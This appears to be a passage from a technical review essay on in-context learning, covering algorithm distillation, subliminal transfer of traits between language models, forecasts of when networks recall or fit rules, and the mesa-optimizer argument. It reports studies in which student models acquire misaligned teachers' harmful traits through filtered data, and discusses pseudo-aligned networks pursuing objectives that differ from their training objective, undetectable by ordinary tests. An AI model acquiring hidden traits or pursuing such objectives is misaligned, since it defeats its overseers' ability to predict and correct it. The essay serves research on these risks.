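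Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, needed only a record of what the source algorithm did. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved its whole history on each one, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimizing

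$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_n \sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here n indexes tasks and t indexes time steps, a is the action, o is the current observation, and h is all the earlier observations, actions and rewards that fit into the transformer's input. Training is pure imitation, since the loss depends only on the probability the transformer gives to the source algorithm's actions, not on how well the transformer does. After training, the weights stay frozen, and the transformer acts in a new task with its own experience as the history.

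The transformer can learn to improve by imitation because the source algorithm improves within each record. For example, if a corridor has a hidden goal at its left end, the source algorithm wanders in the early episodes, then goes left more and more directly after finding a reward there a few times. To predict those later moves, the transformer has to infer the goal's location from earlier rewards. It also has to predict slightly better play than the play in its recent history.

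A network could imitate records of finished expert play perfectly and still not know how to search, because the experts already know where the goal is. Each expert heads straight for it, left in some corridors and right in others. A network trained on these records can only guess when its history is empty. If it guesses wrong, it has no example to follow, because no expert ever went to the wrong end.

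Laskin and colleagues therefore used expert distillation as a control, training the same transformer with the same loss but only on expert records. They also compared the results with those of the source algorithms and of Duan and colleagues' RL², which trains directly for reward.

In the main tasks, an agent had to find something invisible. Dark Room is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal, and the agent observes only its own position. Dark Key-to-Door hides a key and a door, giving 6,561 (81²) possible tasks, of which training covered fewer than 2,000. Watermaze is a three-dimensional room that the agent observes as images, and the goal can be anywhere in it. The training data came from 2,000 learning histories each for Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door, and 4,000 for Watermaze.

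The algorithm-distilled transformer improved from episode to episode in every environment, while expert distillation did not in most of them. The algorithm-distilled transformer also matched the final performance of RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in Watermaze, even though RL² learned from a billion steps of direct interaction.

In another comparison, the researchers filled both transformers' histories with play from partway through a source algorithm's training in Dark Room. The expert-distilled transformer improved slightly and then levelled off, but the algorithm-distilled one kept improving until it was nearly optimal. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, since both networks had the same information about the task and differed only in whether their training records showed improvement.

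The transformer also needed an input history of two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal procedure. With a history much shorter than one episode, it can't compare its current attempt with the last one.

One experiment used slot machines with ten arms to test whether the procedure extends beyond familiar tasks. The better arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. With UCB as the source algorithm, algorithm distillation did nearly as well as UCB on the test machines, so the transformer had not just learned to prefer odd arms. RL² and expert distillation did not come close to UCB's performance.

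Laskin and colleagues also report that the transformer learned new tasks from less experience than the source algorithm needed, though this is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the source algorithms ran many copies in parallel, and each record followed only one copy, which benefited from what the others found. For a source that ran a single copy, the researchers kept only every tenth episode, so the recorded improvement was about ten times as fast. The transformer had also trained on thousands of related tasks, while the source algorithm started each task from scratch and still ended with slightly better performance.

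The transformer has learned a way to improve, but the results do not show that it runs the source algorithm, which adjusted a network's weights by gradient descent. A transformer could instead do well in Dark Room by finding the last reward in its history and returning to the same place.

### Limits of algorithm distillation

Later work has adopted algorithm distillation as a standard baseline and confirmed some of its requirements. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) calls it crucial that the training segments span several episodes. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) extends the method to continuous control and finds that skipping too many episodes makes learning unstable, while skipping too few means training takes more compute and the transformer may learn more slowly.

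The method can also require data from thousands of separate reinforcement learning runs, according to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024). The ability to learn from the history is unstable, and further training can replace it with answers stored in the weights.

A network that imitates another algorithm copies its weaknesses along with its strengths. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) identifies this as a general limitation and trains the transformer to also learn from its history how the environment responds to actions. The transformer can then plan ahead using those predictions, which don't reproduce the source algorithm's poor choices.

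What a network learns also depends on what the records leave out. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, points out that records from unchanging tasks may not teach a network to notice change. If the best arm of a slot machine never changes during a record, the source algorithm settles on it. A transformer that imitates this might keep pulling that arm long after it has stopped paying.

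Laskin and colleagues named episode length as the main limitation, because most tasks of interest have episodes too long for several to fit into a transformer's input. Researchers were still working on this problem in September 2026, when *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) proposed a recurrent version.

### Traits unrelated to the task

In the cases so far, the records concern what the network learns. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can also acquire a trait from records that don't mention it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

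The procedure has four steps, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow closely in their own experiments:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal.
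4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that in the original study, students of a GPT-4.1 teacher that preferred owls chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* reports that harmful traits also transferred, with students of misaligned teachers encouraging crime and violence even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Screening the data for mentions of a trait is therefore not enough to keep students from acquiring it.

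The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about two networks that start from the same weights. One small gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction.

A network with one hidden activation, h = wx, shows how this can happen. It has a task output, c·h, and an unrelated output, u·h. The teacher and student both start with w = 1, c = 1 and u = 2. Training on the task raises the teacher's w to 3, so for an input of 1 its task output is 3 and its unrelated output is 6. The student then trains only to match the unrelated output of 6, and only its w can change. Its w must therefore reach 3, which also raises its task output to 3, even though it never trained on that output.

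The same example shows what happens if the student starts with one weight that differs from the teacher's:

| What differs in the student | Its w after training | Its task output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden weight, w = −5 | 3 | 3 |
| Unrelated output weight, u = −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Task output weight, c = −1 | 3 | −3 |

A different hidden weight makes no difference here, but a different output weight spoils the transfer.

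### Compatible output heads

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found much the same pattern in real networks. Their teacher learned to classify MNIST digits with one set of outputs, the class head. It also had a second set, the auxiliary head, that its training didn't use. The student learned to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The researchers then tested the student on digits, using a class head that the student's training had not changed.

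When teacher and student started from identical weights, enough auxiliary outputs brought the student close to the teacher's accuracy. New random weights in one or both hidden layers made the transfer less efficient but didn't prevent it. More auxiliary outputs helped, presumably because they leave fewer ways to match the teacher's outputs without also matching its hidden activations. For example, if a single output returns the sum of two activations, a target of 6 could mean 3 + 3 or 1 + 5.

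Using new random weights in the auxiliary head severely disrupted the transfer, and using them in the class head reduced accuracy to chance. The transfer still worked when the student had one layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network, as long as both heads matched. Brockers and colleagues conclude that the output heads must be compatible but the hidden layers don't need to start out alike.

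Transfer also depended on the size of the networks and the amount of noise. A student that was much too narrow couldn't match the teacher, and one that was much too wide overfitted the noise. Transfer also collapsed in networks with a very large last hidden layer, even when everything started out identical, because the heads drifted during training. With 1,000 noise images per pass, accuracy levelled off at about 29% however many auxiliary outputs there were.

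The result narrows the requirement of shared initialization but doesn't remove it. Heads are compatible here when the student starts with a copy of the teacher's initial output weights, which independently trained networks wouldn't normally share. The study also used only small image networks. In a language model, one vocabulary matrix produces both numbers and animal names, so the two heads are not separate. Brockers and colleagues leave language models to future work.

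### Evidence from language models

Several explanations of subliminal learning in language models appeared in 2026, and they conflict. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, find that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts roughly like adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its residual stream. Fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher generates teaches the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the data eliminated nearly all of the effect. How a vector affects the random-looking numbers depends on the model, which would explain why a different model learns little from them.

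Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile and a product of LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to each. The rank of the addition limits how many independent changes it can make. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt: one student named wolves 50% of the time when the test used the same opening instruction as its training, but only 13% without that instruction, close to the original model's 9%.

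*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) contradicts the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) that shared initialization is required. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many students with different settings and measured the share that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table shows this share and, for those students only, the median rise in the animal's probability.

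| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

So shared initialization isn't necessary in language models either, but without it the effect is usually tiny. The medians overstate even this, because they leave out the students that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting text.

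Tang and colleagues also got transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues had thought that transfer required more elaborate optimizers, and Nief and colleagues had seen no effect without LoRA. Both groups studied different, larger models, so their observations may hold for those models, but "artifact" now seems too strong as a general description of the effect.

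A teacher model's preference for an animal can affect how often it writes certain numbers, and these frequencies carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

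### Copied skills and learned procedures

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something more complex than a favourite animal can transfer this way. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict the outputs of a small random network. The student trained only on the teacher's word lists and answers to general questions, with all digits removed. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for the best linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. When it learned only from the words the teacher chose, it picked up the format of the answers but explained none of the variation.

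The ability to count letters transferred from teacher to student without the probabilities. The original model answered 27.3% of questions correctly. Students of a teacher trained to count letters reached 44.1% in one setup and 59.8% in another. A control student for the first setup, trained on the original model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6%.

These students learned skills from text that doesn't appear to contain them, so Reading 4 covers more than preferences. But counting letters is a fixed skill, like recognising digits. The experiments didn't test whether any student got better with experience after training, as it would have to if it had acquired a learning procedure.

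Of the cases here, only algorithm distillation, Kirsch and Schmidhuber's imitation of backpropagation, and Duan and colleagues' imitation of the Gittins method pass that test. They differ from ordinary distillation, which also trains by imitation, in that the source was itself learning, the records showed how its behaviour changed with experience, and the network had access to enough of that experience to reproduce the change.

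The same reasoning suggests that ordinary distillation could pass on a learning procedure if the teacher language model answers prompts that contain worked examples of unfamiliar rules. The teacher's answers would depend on those examples, so a student could imitate them reliably only by using the examples too. Training on the same teacher's answers to prompts without examples would not require the student to learn from its prompt.

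## Predicting what a trained network has learned

If a network has learned a way of improving, its training may reveal less about its later behaviour than if it had learned a fixed set of answers. The worry can take the form of an argument:

1. A trained network can contain a learning procedure.
2. What that procedure produces depends on inputs that the network receives after training.
3. Therefore, the training data, the training loss and a fixed set of tests do not settle how the network will behave.

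### Which readings the argument needs

For a network whose weights no longer change, the first premise depends on Reading 3, for which there is good evidence in small networks. The recurrent networks of Hochreiter and Wang learned new functions and new slot machines with frozen weights, using procedures that nobody wrote. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, that neither a transformer's architecture nor its training process specifies the algorithm that learns from the prompt. The dispute over whether language models use gradient descent doesn't matter here, because any procedure that learns from the prompt would be enough.

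Reading 1 can't support the premise because a correction fixed in the weights contains no record of earlier cases. Reading 4 describes one way a learning procedure can get into a network, but the network must still run it, so the premise depends on Reading 3. Reading 2 supports a separate argument about further training. Arnold and colleagues' layered and merged networks gave identical answers but learned new tasks very differently, so no test of their answers could have predicted this difference.

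The second premise is almost true by definition, and it is weaker than it sounds, because every network's output depends on its input. With inner learning, the answer to a question can also change with the examples that come before it, which makes testing harder. If a prompt can contain any five of 100 examples, in any order, each question has about nine billion possible contexts.

The conclusion is true, though partly for reasons unrelated to inner learning. A finite set of tests never fully determines what a program will do on other inputs, and the hidden transfer of traits shows that reading the training data may not reveal everything a network will learn from it. Behaviour can still be predictable when a network contains a learning procedure. Least squares is one such procedure, and anyone who has the examples can calculate its answer in advance. The main difficulty is finding out which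 procedure a network contains when different procedures give the same results in training and in the usual tests.

### Two networks that agree in training

Suppose training covers only two tasks, y = 2x and y = 5x. Each prompt contains two solved examples and a new input, 3. One network stores the slopes 2 and 5 and uses whichever has the smaller squared error on the examples. Another network stores no slopes and instead fits one to the examples by least squares.

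| Examples in the prompt | Answer by recall | Answer by fitting |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 5) and (2, 10) | 15 | 15 |
| (1, 4) and (2, 8) | 15 | 12 |

The first two rows are the training tasks. Both networks have zero loss on them, and held-out prompts with different inputs from the same two tasks wouldn't distinguish them either. The third row is a new task, y = 4x, and only the fitting network gets it right, as in the earlier comparison of Bayesian averaging with least squares.

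The recalling network is much easier to predict in one respect, because it can answer only 6 or 15 for an input of 3, whatever examples the prompt contains. The fitting network can return any number, and whoever writes the prompt decides which. This makes it useful on new tasks, but testers would have to cover a wider range of behaviour.

With noisy examples, the two networks would also differ slightly on the training tasks. If the first example of y = 2x is (1, 2.5) instead of (1, 2), the recalling network still outputs 6, but the fitting network outputs 6.3. Training on a fixed set of noisy tasks therefore rewards recall, and one might expect every network to recall if it trains for long enough.

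### The number of tasks in training

Raventós and colleagues tested this expectation with transformers. Each task was a random linear rule with eight inputs and one noisy output, and each prompt contained up to 16 input–output pairs. They varied M, the number of different rules in training, and compared the networks' predictions with those of two ideal methods. The ideal form of recall is Bayesian averaging over the training rules w_i:

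$$\hat w_{recall} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. In the third row of the example, the slope 5 would get more than 99.9% of the weight if the noise variance were 1. The ideal form of fitting is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It does not use the particular rules from training.

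When trained on up to about 64 rules, an eight-layer transformer behaved much like ideal recall, performing nearly optimally on those rules and poorly on new ones. With more training rules, it behaved more like ridge regression and did far better on new rules than recall could.

More surprisingly, the effect of giving the network more data about each rule, without adding rules, reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. In a range just below this threshold, extra data made the network more like recall, as the noisy example would suggest. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though recall would have had a lower training loss. The threshold was the same whether the extra data came from doubling the number of training steps or the number of prompts per step.

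They also used a test much like the one in the third row of the table, with new rules partway between pairs of training rules. A network trained on 32 rules did no better than ideal recall, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression. Imprecise memory doesn't seem to explain this, because the networks also outperformed a version of recall that blurred each stored rule by the best possible amount.

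The threshold for a four-layer transformer was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and making that small network deeper or wider raised it. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled the threshold, a modest increase given that the number of possible rules grows much faster.

These results support the conclusion of the prediction argument, because a developer can't tell from the loss or the amount of data which method a network uses. But they also show that the number of distinct tasks, which can be measured, helps to predict the method. A developer who counted only training examples could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

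### In-context learning can fade

A network can also change its method during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on prompts with eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from a matching example or recall it from its weights.

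Two tests separated these strategies. In one, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt, so the network could work out the right answer only from the examples. In the other, no example matched the final image, so the network could answer correctly only by using what was stored in its weights.

In a 12-layer transformer trained on 1,600 characters, in-context learning appeared and later disappeared, while recall slowly improved and the training loss fell throughout. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to show the decline, but most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. In-context learning faded at every depth the researchers tried. With more characters, it peaked higher and faded more slowly. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the peak, but a very uneven mix prevented in-context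 learning from appearing.

Prediction is harder here than it would be with two separate networks. If a tester had checked for in-context learning at its peak, the conclusion would have been correct for that version of the network but not for the later one, and the training loss would not have shown the change.

Something other than plain recall can replace in-context learning. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the loss of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer with only two labelled images per prompt. Suppose that character X always has the label 24 in training and character Y always has 25. A test prompt swaps the labels and then asks about X. A network that learns from the prompt answers 25, while one that relies on training answers 24. The transformer first used the labels in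 the prompt and later used the ones from training.

But when the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network barely did better than chance. When the correct label was present but paired with the wrong image, the fully trained network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. The network had learned to treat the prompt as a list of candidate labels and to choose among them using associations stored in its weights. A researcher who tested only for pure in-context learning and pure recall would have found neither strategy.

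Inspecting the network could also have been misleading. Its second layer contained induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier matches and copy from them. When the researchers put the final second layer into copies of the network saved at different points in training, the copies' behaviour hardly changed, except in those saved very early. The switch happened in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to the current one. So an induction head in the second layer doesn't show that a network is learning from the examples in its prompt.

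### Forecasting recall or fitting

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula that combines the number of tasks with the length of training, weighing each method's accuracy against its complexity. Recall usually predicts the training data better, but it has to store every task. Fitting is simpler, so the formula favours it early in training, before the evidence for recall has built up.

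For N training steps on D tasks, the log-odds of recall over fitting are

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

ΔL is the average amount by which recall beats fitting on the training data. The last term is the penalty for recall's extra complexity. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each method needs and measured the resulting file size. The constants α, β and γ describe how efficiently the network learns from data, how strongly it favours simple methods, and how much the difference in loss counts. The forecast is then a weighted average of the two methods' predictions, in which recall has the share

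$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}$$

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, recall's advantage ΔL is 0.1 and the complexity penalty is 5:

| Training steps | Evidence for recall | Log-odds | Share of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −4 | 2% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 99% |

This network would fit rules early in training and recall them later, which is the fading that Singh and colleagues observed. If extra tasks double the penalty to 10, the halfway point moves from 2,500 steps to 10,000. Extra tasks can also make the two methods' predictions more alike, which reduces ΔL and delays recall further. If ΔL becomes small enough, the network may not switch within any practical length of training, which would look like a task-diversity threshold.

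Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task like the one with handwritten characters, and on draws of coloured balls from an urn. In the urn task, recall means working out which training urn the balls came from, and fitting means estimating the mixture from the colours drawn so far. They trained 72 sets of 11 networks, varying the length of the prompts, the size of the tasks and the width of the networks. For each set, they fitted the three constants to the networks' predictions at some combinations of N and D, then forecast the predictions at the other combinations without using the networks' weights.

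The forecasts closely matched the networks' predictions. They explained an average of 97% of the variation in regression, had an average agreement of 0.92 in classification, and had an average rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. In all three settings, the forecast share of recall had a correlation of at least 0.98 with how close the networks were to recall. As the formula implies, the time before in-context learning faded grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two observed switches came later than predicted. Wider networks tended more towards recall, consistent with the higher thresholds of larger networks in the regression study.

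According to Wurgaft and colleagues, another 2025 account, by Carroll and colleagues, starts from different assumptions and reaches a similar trade-off between loss and complexity. But it makes only qualitative predictions, because its measure of complexity depends on the network's architecture and the researchers could not calculate it for the ideal methods.

### Whether the threshold is permanent

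In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the networks moved closer to both ideal fitting and ideal recall over 100,000 steps, but approached recall faster. Wurgaft and colleagues reject the idea that a network above the task-diversity threshold only moves towards fitting.

The two groups disagree partly because they measure distance differently, and both can be right about the same network. Suppose a network's distance from fitting falls from 10 to 4, while its distance from recall falls from 12 to 5. Raventós and colleagues measured the distance from fitting, which has shrunk. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much closer the network is to fitting than to recall, and that difference has also shrunk, from 2 to 1.

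Researchers still disagree about what would happen in much longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues think a network above the threshold would probably turn away from fitting eventually. Raventós and colleagues trained their four-layer transformer for two million steps and found that above the threshold it kept approaching ridge regression. That result can't rule out a later reversal, so developers should probably assume that being above the threshold delays a reversal for a long time but may not prevent it.

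### What the forecasts leave out

The formula's accuracy overstates its ability to forecast what a network will learn. Someone has to specify both candidate methods beforehand, which requires knowing the training tasks and the distribution they came from. A plausible list can easily omit the right method, as the hybrid strategy in the two-layer transformer shows. The three constants also come from the behaviour of already trained networks. In three of the classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the estimated code size of the fitting method by five to get a good match.

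A more serious gap is that the accuracy figures cover only prompts from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how networks performed on new tasks and saw the same fading, but they leave forecasts of individual predictions on those tasks to later work. In the example with slopes 2 and 5, the high accuracy would apply to the first two rows of the table, but the third row is the one that matters.

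### Errors partway through learning

Even if we correctly predict that a network fits rules to its prompt, we still don't know what mistakes it will make when it has only a few examples. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, found that these mistakes don't resemble those of an ordinary network partway through training.

He compared ordinary networks, which train on a single task, with LSTMs that, like Hochreiter's, learned new tasks in their activations. In one experiment, the networks had to learn a matrix whose components varied in strength. For instance, one output might be 2 times the first input and another 0.04 times the second, making the second component 50 times weaker. An ordinary network took about nine times as long to learn a component that much weaker, while the LSTMs took only 1.05 times as long. The LSTMs also needed roughly a thousandth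 as many examples overall.

The pattern was the same in two other experiments. In learning a sum of five waves, the ordinary network took 6.4 times as long to learn the fastest wave as the slowest, compared with 1.5 times for the LSTMs. In a reward task with five situations, each with a different best action, an ordinary learner took about 400 times as long to learn the last situation as the first, compared with 4.3 times for the LSTMs. In the regression experiments, the ordinary learner still learned in stages when it was an LSTM, so the architecture didn't cause the difference.

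A half-trained ordinary network may have learned the strongest pattern well and the weak ones hardly at all, while a network that learns from its prompt may have partly learned all of them. A safety test designed on the assumption that the most prominent patterns are always learned first would check the second kind of network for the wrong errors.

This difference is fairly predictable. In both regression experiments, Bayesian inference with the right assumptions about the training tasks also learned all the components at about the same time. The same comparison suggests that the LSTMs should fail on tasks that are unlikely or impossible under those assumptions, and they did. They never fully learned components much stronger than those in training, and an LSTM trained only on the three fastest waves didn't fit the slower ones at all.

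The LSTMs' errors also depended on how far their outer training had progressed. Early in that training, they learned slow waves better than fast ones, as ordinary networks do, but in matrix regression they learned weak components better than strong ones, the reverse of the ordinary order. So predicting a learner's errors requires knowing both its type and how complete its training is.

### Beyond small synthetic tasks

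The 2023 study of fading includes the experiments closest to language. Singh and colleagues replaced the handwritten characters with token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and word pieces, from the original LLaMA models. They grouped these into 3,200 classes of five tokens each. Whenever in-context learning appeared, it later faded, and sooner than it had with images. But the prompts were still artificial sequences of items and labels, and the networks were still small transformers trained from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

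These results are hard to apply directly to language. In regression, each rule is one task, so researchers can count the tasks. For language, Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or how to measure their diversity. Two translation exercises might count as one task or two, and a threshold of 16,000 tasks means little without a way to count them. The forecasting formula has the same problem because its recall method needs a list of the training tasks.

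Rabinowitz is similarly cautious about extending his results to complex real-world tasks. He expects other learners to behave like his LSTMs if they approximate Bayesian inference with suitable assumptions, but their behaviour could differ if they first have to work out which kind of task they face, as language models often do.

Researchers could probably run a partial test without dividing all of language into tasks. They could add artificial tasks to ordinary training text, varying how many there are and how often each recurs. They could then fit the formula to small models and early training, and use it to forecast when a larger model will recall the added tasks and when it will fit new ones. The test prompts would have to include tasks that never appeared in the text, because recall and fitting can produce the same answers on tasks that did.

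## Controlling what a trained network learns and keeps

Developers would depend less on forecasts if they could decide what a network learns. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that training may not give them that control, even when the training objective is exactly what they want, because a network might acquire an objective of its own as well as a way of learning.

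### The mesa-optimizer argument

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because all the searching was done by the person who designed it. Gradient descent is one, since it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that also searches, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The argument has three steps:

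1. Training may select a network that is itself an optimizer.
2. The network's objective may differ from the training objective.
3. The difference may show only in conditions that were absent from training.

One reason to expect training to select an optimizer is that search can adapt to each new case. Suppose an environment contains N situations that each need a different policy, and training has a total budget P of optimization. Building a network that does x units of optimization itself, in whatever situation it meets, costs f(x). Training has to spread the rest of the budget over all N situations, so each one receives

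$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If the budget is 1,000 and each unit of x uses 100 of it, then with ten situations, a network that does no search gets 100 units in each, while one that uses the whole budget for search gets 10. With 1,000 situations, the network without search gets 1 unit in each and the one with search still gets 10. Search does better once the number of situations exceeds the amount of budget that one unit of x uses. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it has some loose support from the regression experiments, in which transformers recalled the rules from training when there were few of them and fitted new rules when there were many.

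Another reason is compression. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space to store than a general method for finding paths, so a training process that favours short programs might produce the general method even if the network is trained on only one maze.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that gradient descent doesn't look for short programs. Human programmers do, because their time costs more than computer time. Gradient descent adjusts a computation with a fixed number of steps and fixed memory, and any capacity used to compare candidates can't be used for a better direct policy. It therefore probably produces a large bundle of heuristics. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where search may need little computation compared with the alternatives. A commenter replied that good search spends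 little effort on listing candidates. People solving a hard problem mostly work on subproblems and analogies, so search may need much less computation than the post assumes.

The second step relies on the fact that training scores only what a network does. In symbols, gradient descent chooses the weights θ, and the network uses its own objective to choose a policy π:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{base}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{mesa}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

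Training never compares its objective, O_base, with O_mesa. Suppose a network gets a reward for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Aiming for a door and aiming for something red earn the same reward in every training maze. If the network later meets blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may competently pursue the wrong thing. This is the third step, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network pseudo-aligned.

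"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) states that systems existing at the time contained no dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. It also assumes that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, and says this needs more work.

### Fitting a regression and pursuing a goal

Whether the transformers that fit regressions in a forward pass are proof of the first step depends on what counts as optimization. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try many candidates and get a score for each, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one path, and every step matters. A heat-seeking missile is a controller because it can't fly several routes and keep the best. The definition used by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection and leaves out control, although the two can be combined.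 A chess program is a controller because it plays each game only once, but it chooses its moves by search.

The regression layers are a borderline case of search. In the worked example with linear attention, each layer used a formula to compute its slope from the previous layer's, without comparing several slopes and keeping the best. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, its author says that even five steps of gradient descent inside a network wouldn't be very search-like, because most of the work is in setting up the starting state and the error signal. A method that solves the equations directly doesn't evaluate any candidates.

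A looser definition would count these layers as optimizers, but they would still be far from pursuing a goal. They minimize the squared error on the pairs in the prompt, and because the weights fix that objective, no prompt can make them minimize another kind of error. A network with a goal in the world would take the consequences of its output into account, but these layers have no model of what happens after they return an answer. If any answer above 5 switched off the computer, they would still return one whenever the pairs in the prompt implied it.

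The networks that learned to play slot machines come closer, since their outputs bring rewards. Demski treats this problem as control because each pull matters for both its payout and its information. But remembering which arm has paid can be enough to play well, so the evidence for Reading 3 shows that training can produce adaptation but is only weak evidence on whether it produces search for ways to reach a goal.

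Hubinger defended the narrow definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), arguing that it's hard to say how likely training is to produce an optimizer without knowing what one looks like inside. This is a fair point about research, but it doesn't make the excluded systems safe. Demski thinks a controller could also be severely misaligned, though not by planning a betrayal. For example, in a game where keys open chests, a small network that does no explicit search can learn to go to the nearest key, which is a poor policy when there are more keys than it needs.

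So the second and third steps of the argument don't really depend on the first. Any network can learn the wrong regularity, and search would mainly make it better at pursuing that regularity in unfamiliar situations. Redwood Research later proposed a similar model of training, in which training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. The pattern can be as small as a tendency to close brackets and need not be a coherent long-term goal.

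### Whether internal learning defeats interpretability

If behaviour in training can't reveal what a network has learned, an alternative is to look inside it, but Cannell (2021), in *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, predicted that this would fail. Computer vision researchers designed feature detectors by hand until networks that learned their own features replaced them. Cannell expected learned architectures and learning rules to replace hand-designed ones in the same way in the 2020s. Networks would reconfigure both as their data changed, and would become more opaque as a result.

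Pope replied that the parts of a network have their own interpretability problem. If one part detects leaves and another uses its output to detect trees, the second must be able to decode that output. It must also be able to send back a signal for how the first should change, which gradients now provide. The more varied and adaptable the parts become, the more they need a common code. Since the whole network has to produce output that people understand, it must contain something that translates this code. Pope cited the logit lens, which applies a language model's final readout to its middle layers, as evidence that the translation works throughout the network.

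Cannell answered that a computer from the 1950s and one from 2021 both produce readable output, yet the newer one is far harder to understand. He also said his post explored something of a worst case. A fixed network might be manageable, but not one that changes faster than people can study it. By the end, the disagreement was mostly about how complex such systems will become, how quickly the resources needed to understand them will grow, and how much anyone will be willing to commit.

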